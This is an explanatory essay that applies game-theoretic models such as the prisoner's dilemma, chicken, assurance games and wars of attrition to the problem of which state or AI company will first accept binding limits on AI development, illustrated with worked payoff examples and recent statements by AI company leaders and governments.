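# Commitment problems and the first concession in international AI safety agreements

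## The problem of the first concession

An international AI safety agreement is a deal in which states, or the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, accept limits on how far or how fast they develop it. Several people whom such a deal would bind have said they would welcome it provided everyone else joined, but hardly anyone offers to go first. Strategists studied the same reluctance in the nuclear arms race, and economists and political scientists have since applied the strategists' models to AI.

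Two heads of AI companies described the difficulty in public at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to an account by the journalist Robert Wright reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

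In a separate session, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, discussed something milder. Hassabis thought that a slightly slower pace might help society get the technology right, but that it would take coordination. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* quotes Amodei as agreeing: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was confident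 that the two of them could work that out.

Later accounts sometimes merge the two sessions and wrongly suggest that Amodei endorses a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. The simplest models of the problem don't make that distinction, because they give each party only two actions. Racing means continuing to develop at full speed, and pausing means accepting any binding limit, whether a speed limit or a full halt. Under these definitions, Amodei can want a mutual pause while opposing a stop.

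### Binding limits and voluntary pledges

A limit binds a party when someone else can detect and penalize a breach, so the party cannot drop the limit at will. A compute cap, for example, would legally limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model. A training pause would temporarily forbid training runs above some size or capability. Mandatory outside testing would allow training but keep a model off the market until an independent body had approved it. Within a country, courts and regulators can enforce any of these limits. No such authority exists between states, so a treaty binds them only as far as each side can inspect the other and respond to violations.

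The same measure can start as a voluntary commitment and later become a requirement. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led testing body. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), once the tests had proved effective, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. Semafor reported that the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown if the tests found major risks.

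The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is only a pledge. The signatories promised four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. None of the four layers limits what a company may train, and any signatory can leave.

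A first concession is stricter than a pledge because it means accepting a binding limit before a rival has accepted one. The nearest recent case is Anthropic's. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's; companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit them too, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic's commitment makes later promises easier to check, but it rests on the company's own word and does not limit how fast Anthropic can move. The plan's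 limits on pace require rivals and governments to act as well.

### Two meanings of "first mover"

Writers on AI competition use "first mover" in two opposing senses. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the first mover is the country that first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the report's model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them then builds AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration. When the perceived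 risks are higher, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still accelerate. Neither country can choose to leave AGI unbuilt, so the model covers how fast and how carefully to build it, but not whether to stop.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms deciding when to stop developing. Each would like the other to stop first, so going first is a disadvantage. The term "first-mover advantage" is best kept for the gain from building first, and "first concession" for holding back first. The more a country or firm expects to gain from building first, the more it risks by conceding first.

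### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory describes a situation like this by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that records how much a player values an outcome overall, including any risk of disaster. Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes, and the table gives one player's payoff in each.

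| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pauses** | R | S |
| **Player races** | T | P |

The letters are the initials of the textbook names for the payoffs. T (temptation) is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, R (reward) for mutual restraint, P (punishment) for a mutual race, and S (sucker's payoff) for pausing alone. The rival has its own payoff table, which may differ from this one.

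An action is a dominant strategy if it leaves a player better off than the alternative, whatever the rival does. Racing is dominant when T exceeds R and P exceeds S. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. If racing is dominant for both players, the only equilibrium is a mutual race, even if both would prefer a mutual pause. To reach the pause, both would have to change their choices together, and neither can make the other do so.

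Almost everything turns on how a player ranks the four payoffs. Four rankings, given here from best to worst, recur in the debate on AI:

- Prisoner's dilemma (T, R, P, S): racing pays more whatever the rival does, yet both players prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.
- Chicken (T, R, S, P): each wants the other to yield, but would rather yield alone than have nobody yield.
- Assurance game, or stag hunt (R, T, P, S): each will pause if sure that the rival pauses, and race otherwise.
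- Deadlock (T, P, R, S): the player prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause.

Journalists usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer did so when covering the Davos remarks, as did Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which reported on a petition for slower development that OpenAI researchers had signed. The reason given is that each company would like to slow down but none will do so alone, which is equally true of an assurance game. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were certain that all its rivals had paused. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead, and in an assurance game it would pause too. Taken at face value, Hassabis's "I think so" rules out deadlock and suggests an assurance game, though he was answering a hypothetical question on a stage and his answer did not commit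 him to anything.

The ranking can also change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does while the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further progress. Once the risk is high enough, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

### Three obstacles to a deal

When nobody pauses AI development, an outsider cannot tell why from that fact alone. There are at least three possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

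An agreement may offer no shared gain. If even one party prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, it will not want to sign any agreement, however it is drafted, unless its beliefs or payoffs change. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026, but *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. President Trump, one of those forces, said at the signing of the accord later that month that "You're going to have a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS. A winner-take-all contest creates a deadlock if a government also expects to win and thinks the common danger is small, but a party that expected to lose would be glad to settle.

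A refusal to halt AI development can be well reasoned. Amodei opposes a full stop on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that the technology can be built safely. He still wants a slower pace, so whether an agreement would benefit all parties can depend on which limit it sets.

Parties who do see a gain may disagree over who yields. Any agreement has to settle whose lead survives, whose laboratories open to inspectors, and who concedes while the other is still advancing. Amodei would have the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Washington may see this as prudent. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, in a passage that Alberto quotes, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from AI governance. This can be read as an objection to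 the terms rather than to restraint itself, since China would be slowing down while already behind and still subject to the chip controls.

Finally, the parties may agree on the terms and still not trust each other to keep them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides would prefer fails because both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Amodei named this obstacle at Davos, and it applies to the United States as well as China. Transformer judged that after a year of American conduct abroad, any agreement that relied on trust in the United States looked out of reach. Inspection and penalties can help with a commitment problem, but they can do little about a deadlock. A government that wants no deal may also find it convenient to blame the other side's untrustworthiness.

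The agreements that Washington and Beijing reached in the autumn of 2026 mostly avoid all three difficulties. In September they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). None of these commitments requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, said that Trump's confidence in an American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

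### From nuclear strategy to AI

Rivals can get stuck in an outcome that neither can escape by acting alone. Abraham and colleagues trace this idea to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960 and Glenn Snyder's of 1971. Schelling, an economist, treated conflict as bargaining between parties who also share an interest in avoiding disaster, and his tactics for making threats and promises believable still shape the field. Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken as models of international politics. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had already likened nuclear brinkmanship to the drivers' game that gave chicken its name.

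In 1978 Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself alarms its neighbours, especially when they cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This ambiguity is acute in AI, since the same general model may be useful for both medical research and cyberattacks.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman brought this tradition to AI in 2016 with a model of teams that race to build it and choose how much safety to give up for speed. They asked how the teams' capability, their enmity and what they know about one another affect the chance of a disaster. Abraham and colleagues object that the model leaves out what drives the teams to invest in the race. Fudenberg and Koh object that the race is static, so the model doesn't address who can observe whom or how rivals coordinate over time. A first concession therefore cannot happen in the model,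 because no team can stop, be seen to stop, and wait for the others to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh model the race over time. Two firms advance steadily until each decides to stop for good, and the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm is. A firm that stops alone keeps earning from the technology it already has, but its rival's progress can reduce those earnings. The risk of disaster also remains, because the rival is still pushing the frontier forward.

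## Which game describes the stalemate

Nobody can look up how a government or company ranks a mutual pause against a mutual race, but people do publicly state some of the beliefs behind that ranking, such as how much winning would be worth and how likely a disaster is. Depending on the numbers assigned to those beliefs, the same small model can produce deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the assurance game.

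### One model, four games

Two evenly matched players each choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If at least one races, either there is a disaster and each player gets −100, or one player wins safely and gets 10 while the other gets −5. A player that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, they have equal chances of winning. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

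Write W for the payoff from winning, L for losing and D for disaster, so that W = 10, L = −5 and D = −100. The risk of disaster is p1 when one player races and p2 when both do. The four payoffs are then:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − p1)W + p1D
- S = (1 − p1)L + p1D
- P = (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 + p2D

| Risk with one racer (p1) | Risk with two (p2) | T | R | S | P | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
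| 1% | 1% | 8.9 | 0 | −5.95 | 1.475 | Deadlock | Both race |
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −9.75 | −2.625 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| 5% | 15% | 4.5 | 0 | −9.75 | −12.875 | Chicken | One races, the other pauses |
| 15% | 15% | −6.5 | 0 | −19.25 | −12.875 | Assurance game | Both pause, or both race |

A 1% risk takes only about one point off each payoff that involves racing. A mutual race is then an even bet between winning 10 and losing 5, minus that small deduction, and both players prefer it to a mutual pause. At 5% the deduction is large enough to make a mutual race worse than a mutual pause, but a player whose rival has paused still gains 4.5 by racing. At 15% even a certain lead is not worth the danger, so each player would pause if the other did. Racing is still the better reply to a racing rival, because the disaster is equally likely whether or not the player joins the race, and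 a player who races might at least win.

In the chicken case, a lone racer creates a 5% risk and a second racer triples it. That increase is large enough that a player would rather lose than join the race.

If the second racer adds no risk, these payoffs change the game from deadlock to the prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 2.4%, and from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game at 9.1%. Expert estimates fall on both sides of 9.1%. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. They also cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Their own model uses 15%. Two well-informed people could therefore agree about what winning and losing are worth and still disagree about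 which game they are in.

### The case for deadlock

Some American politicians talk as though the risk were close to the 1% in the first row. President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress hurried to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He also said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026) in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei disagree about slowing down but agree that China must not catch up. In the model, the two men could have similar values for W and L but very different estimates of the risk.

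Deadlock becomes more likely if the loser also benefits, as the second country does in Abraham and colleagues' model. If losing were worth 2 instead of −5 in the example, a mutual race would have a higher payoff than a mutual pause at any risk up to 5.7%. The model also leaves out any losses from pausing. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would count every year of delay as a loss, which lowers R and also makes deadlock more likely.

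However, many of the statements that sound like deadlock are about pausing alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote. They read this as an objection to a unilateral moratorium, and Johnson was likewise talking about what Congress might do alone. Both men were comparing pausing alone (S) with a mutual race (P). S is worse than P in deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so their remarks do not show whether they would reject a pause that China had verifiably accepted. Trump's wish to keep the American lead is also ambiguous, because a mutual pause might preserve it.

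A second group of writers concedes that the risk may be high but considers the prize decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Hunter Ash, another opponent of a pause, wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both passages and argues against them. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other side will get it first. In a paper titled *The Suicide Region*, the economist David Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait.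 He argues that they are in a contest in which each side moves early to pre-empt the other.

A decisive prize produces deadlock only for a side that is confident enough of winning. Suppose the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so that L = −10. An even race then has an expected value of zero before counting the danger, and any risk makes it worse than a mutual pause. At a 5% risk, a side would need to believe its chance of winning is above 76%, which is plausible only if the players are unequal. Both sides can believe this at once, though at most one can be right. Without such confidence, the fear of coming second leads to a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, in both of which a mutual pause would leave everyone better off.

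The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the prize is decisive. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a nuclear rival's arsenal in a first strike or defend perfectly against one. A state with a large AI lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, both W and L are closer to zero than many strategists think. Halving them in the example limits deadlock to risks below 1.2%, and the assurance game begins at 4.8%. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so they can still race for a prize that does not exist.

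### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Most published models leave out deadlock and focus on whether a player would race against a rival that had paused. If so, an agreement needs penalties; otherwise, good information about the rival may be enough.

Abraham and colleagues reduce the question to one inequality. If one country races and the other keeps to the baseline pace, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of building AGI first. Racing against a restrained rival thus raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The price is a shared cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war, and which both countries pay if either of them races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

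(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game when the inequality runs the other way. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 an assurance game.

The model's assumptions rule out chicken and deadlock in advance. One racing country already brings the whole of *c*, so a country facing a racer adds no danger by racing too, and it improves its odds of being first. That excludes chicken. Deadlock is excluded because a mutual race gives each country the same even odds as mutual restraint, minus *c*. Abraham and colleagues call chicken "generally unrealistic" for AGI, but on their payoffs it is impossible unless *c* is negative, meaning that acceleration makes the world safer. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries created more risk than one. Their model therefore explains well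 what separates the other two games, but it cannot show that chicken and deadlock do not apply.

They also let the countries choose repeatedly. Game theorists have long known that players caught in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they expect to meet again indefinitely, because each can punish a breach later. If they know which round is the last, cooperation unravels: nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both will cheat in it, which removes the reason to behave in the round before, and so on back to the start. The arrival of AGI ends the game, but nobody knows when it will come. Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that in each round AGI fails to arrive with some fixed probability, here called *k*. Until it arrives, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let *C* be a country's interim return when both hold back and *F* its return when it races alone.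 If each country picks one policy and sticks to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *k*)/*k*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, the bracket equals 1. Restraint then has to yield 0.11 more per round than racing alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 more if the chance is 50%. The closer AGI seems, the harder it is for the interim returns to outweigh the final prize. This condition is hard to meet for companies that earn money from each new model, because *F* is then probably larger than *C*.

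The condition is easier to meet if countries can retaliate. Under a "grim trigger", both countries hold back until one races, and then both race permanently. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, this threat sustains restraint as long as each country does better per round under mutual restraint than in a mutual race. The gain from racing alone hardly matters, because it lasts for only one round. The threat works only if each country can find out what the other is doing.

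In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might yield), repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. In both RAND papers, cooperation therefore becomes possible when the shared danger is large enough, but only Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help.

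*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses almost the same payoffs as the worked example. Its P(doom) is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. The game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game at

P(doom) = W/(W + |D|)

which is where T falls to zero. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash had argued that the logic of deterrence fails unless P(doom) is "well north of 50%", but by this formula a threshold of 50% means that a disaster is no worse than victory is good. Losing does not enter the formula, because a player deciding whether to race against a paused rival is in no danger of losing. However terrible second place may be, it cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make a player more reluctant to rely on the rival.

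The result depends on whose losses count. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a disaster hurts firms only by ending their future profits. A firm that counts only those losses has a much smaller |D| relative to W than a government responsible for its citizens' lives, so it will hold back only at a higher risk. Heads of AI companies who call extinction a real possibility may personally weigh it as a government would, although their shareholders' accounts do not include it.

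In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) use a different argument to reach the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument two beliefs held by advocates of racing, that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that well-informed states care above all about survival. They then argue that both beliefs make racing more dangerous. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished. An advantage large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence would probably require a sudden leap in capability, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control. Whoever controlled the system could also overpower the checks and balances of their own democracy. If there is no sudden leap, much of this argument no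 longer applies, but much of the reason to race disappears too.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for a mutual pause, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for pausing alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the order clear.) A state with these payoffs should pause if it puts the chance of its rival pausing above one in nine. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. How imperfect it could be depends heavily on the numbers. In the fourth row of the worked example, where the risk is 15%, a player has to be about 50% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. At a risk of 30%, it has to be only 19% sure.

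Distrust can keep states racing even if they agree about the danger. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. It will race, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections brought its estimate for China below 10%, it would hold back, even if it still thought the technology was just as dangerous.

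The payoff table takes the rival's choice as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that in practice one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. A government that hopes to benefit from racing against a paused rival may therefore be counting on an outcome that its own racing makes less likely. If the rival is sure to match its choice, the government is choosing between a mutual pause and a mutual race, and the pause is better in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

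*Cooperating against Catastrophe* turns this idea into a dynamic model. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. The danger grows as the most advanced model gets further ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means letting capability grow no faster than safety. Fudenberg and Koh combine the dangers of a race into one number, the effective hazard, and find two thresholds:

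- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. This is a deadlock.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, as in an assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

When *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms in a race that neither wants.

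Between the thresholds, the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each sees the other's progress immediately and a firm that breaks away starts a race without getting a head start. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a time before deploying them, breaking away does give a head start. Provided the risk can never rise above the upper threshold, pacing then survives only if this delay is shorter than a critical length. With a longer delay, both firms would still prefer mutual pacing to a race, but each would gain by cheating, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms with the same profits and danger can therefore be in either game, depending on how quickly each can see what the other is building.

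The period over which players count their gains can matter as much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is a deadlock. The payoffs are 2.4 for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. But unsafe choices add to a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, both would do better by being safe, although unsafe development still has the higher payoff in every round. A company that considers only one release at a time could likewise mistake a dilemma for a deadlock.

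### When chicken fits

Chicken requires a player to prefer losing to joining the race. In the worked example, with a lone racer creating a 5% risk, that happens only if the risk with two racers is above about 12%. For other values of p1 the requirement is

p2 > 0.073 + 0.927 × p1

so the second racer has to add roughly seven percentage points. The lone racer's risk also has to stay below 9.1%, or racing alone would no longer be tempting. If the second racer adds nothing, P is always higher than S, by half the difference between winning and losing multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. This is why *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cannot produce chicken. It assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter, and there is only ever one winner.

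How much danger a second racer adds is an open question. The simplest reason to expect more is that either project could fail. If each independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be 9.75%, which is less than 12%. In the example, independent failures produce chicken only if each project's risk is between 7.3% and 9.1%. Above that range, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this "harmony", and it requires no treaty. The LessWrong post's author accepts, in a reply to a reader, that harmony could cover the whole upper range of risks if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

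Roussel and colleagues model a smaller effect, in which a second racer adds to the risk of catastrophe because it might have won safely if it had paused. When the two states are evenly matched and fairly certain of what superintelligence requires, a lone racer wins about 82% of the time, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 12%. When both race, the risk is 15%, an increase of less than three points.

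Competition might also make each project more dangerous than it would be alone. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. A lone racer, free of that pressure, could take its time. If that kept its risk to 1%, the game would become chicken at a combined risk of 8.2%. Sarah Kreps instead sees the danger in a long period of uncertainty, during which states may misjudge one another's capabilities, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Her argument concerns conflict between states, whereas Brundage also worries about accidents, so both could be partly right. The volume's editors point out that competitive pressure may make openness less likely, which weakens her case. In the editors' summaries, neither Brundage nor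 Kreps says whether a second racer adds two percentage points of risk or ten, which is the figure needed to tell whether the game is chicken.

The stalemate could also be a game of chicken if pausing alone is less harmful to the country that pauses than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow them too, so limits on computing power or research methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If pausing did not weaken the United States' competitive position at all, it would face only the 5% risk from China's continued development, and its payoff for pausing alone would rise from −9.75 to −5. The combined risk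 needed for chicken would then fall to 7.3%, and two independent 5% risks would be enough. These figures apply only to the United States, and China's payoffs could be quite different.

If the game is chicken, a mutual pause is not stable, because each player would gain 4.5 by racing once the other had stopped. Besides the two equilibria in which one side races and the other pauses, there is a third, in which neither can predict what the other will do. If the rival races with probability *q*, the payoffs in the table make pausing worth −9.75*q* on average and racing worth 4.5(1 − *q*) − 12.875*q*. The two are equal when *q* = 4.5/7.625, or about 0.59. If each side races with that probability, neither can do better by changing its plans.

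Both then race about 35% of the time, exactly one races 48% of the time, and both pause 17% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is 7.6%. Each player's average payoff is −5.75, although each would get 0 if both paused. A mediator whom both sides trusted could make it less likely that both race by privately telling each whether to race or pause.

The 59% is better understood as each side's uncertainty about whether the other will give way, since no government would decide such a matter at random. The figure falls as the mutual race becomes more dangerous. If the risk with two racers were 25% instead of 15%, each side would race only about a quarter of the time, both would race 6% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster would drop to 3.5%. This drop happens only if both sides recognize the danger and each knows that the other does. A government that publicly dismisses the risk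 can make its rival more willing to yield, which gives it a reason to sound less worried than it is.

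## How long each side waits for the other to stop first

In chicken, each player chooses once, but governments and companies can reconsider every month. A party that is racing can accept a limit later, so it also has to decide how long to wait for its rival to accept one first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting harms both sides and whoever yields first gets the worse outcome. John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists later applied it to declining industries, where each firm hopes the other will close first, and political scientists applied it to arms control and trade talks.

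### What the waiting costs

Suppose each side loses 1 for every month it waits and gains 12 if its rival yields first. Waiting another month is worthwhile if the chance that the rival yields during that month is above one in twelve, and not if it is below. Both sides can keep waiting only if the chance is exactly one in twelve, which leaves each indifferent between yielding now and holding on. In general, if each side loses *c* per month of waiting and gains *V* by outlasting its rival, it concedes at a rate of *c*/*V* per month. Bulow (2004) derives this rate from that indifference in a set of lecture notes. The rate describes each side's uncertainty about the other, as the 59% does in the game of chicken.

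If each of the two sides concedes at a rate of 1/12 per month, the first concession comes after six months on average. About 14% of contests last more than a year, and about 2% last more than two. Because the rate never changes, two sides that have held out for a year can still expect to wait another six months.

Over those six months, each side loses an average of 6 by waiting, which cancels out the 6 it can expect from an even chance of winning 12. On average, then, neither side does any better than if it had yielded on the first day, and their combined losses equal the value of the prize. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each could have expected to gain 6. But a side that thinks it can outlast its rival will not accept even odds, and the loser of the toss may hold out anyway to see whether the winner is serious.

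In an AI race, *c* would include the risk both sides face while neither has stopped. Doubling *c* halves the average wait to three months, but each side still loses 6 on average. Greater danger therefore shortens this kind of stalemate without reducing the total loss to each side.

When the sides have unequal stakes, the formula implies, strangely, that the side with more to gain is more likely to yield first. Each side must concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding, so that rate depends on what the other side would win. If outlasting the rival is worth 24 to one side and 12 to the other, the side with more to gain concedes at twice the rate and yields first two times out of three.

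There are also equilibria in which one side yields immediately because it expects the other never to. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, showed that these equilibria always exist, whereas those with prolonged waiting require further conditions. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that the equilibria with prolonged waiting disappear if the payoffs from staying in fluctuate at random and the two sides would get different payoffs from quitting. Both conditions probably hold for the United States and China. If each knew exactly what the other stood to gain and lose, one of them should therefore yield immediately. A long stalemate is easier to explain if each side is unsure how much the other can bear.

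### Patience and the terms of a deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combined the war of attrition with the problem of enforcement. He argued that almost every attempt at international cooperation involves two problems in sequence. States first have to agree on one of many possible deals, and then they have to keep each other from breaking it. Political scientists had usually asked instead whether a given dispute was a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or something else.

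In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Until one gives in, both lose out by not cooperating. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a state that cheats gains until the other notices and cooperation ends for good.

The deal holds if the states care enough about the future and detect cheating quickly. Here Fearon agrees with earlier work on cooperation. But a state that cares about the future also has more reason to hold out for its favourite deal, because it will enjoy the better terms for longer. Let *x* be the first state's yearly benefit from its favourite deal and *y* its benefit from the other, with the second state receiving 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. If *r* is the rate at which both discount the future and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their yearly costs without a deal, the expected wait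 is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Fearon gives an example in which *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the average wait is one year, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. At 2%, the average wait would be five years, and they would agree within a year 18% of the time. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium; in others, one side may give in at the start.

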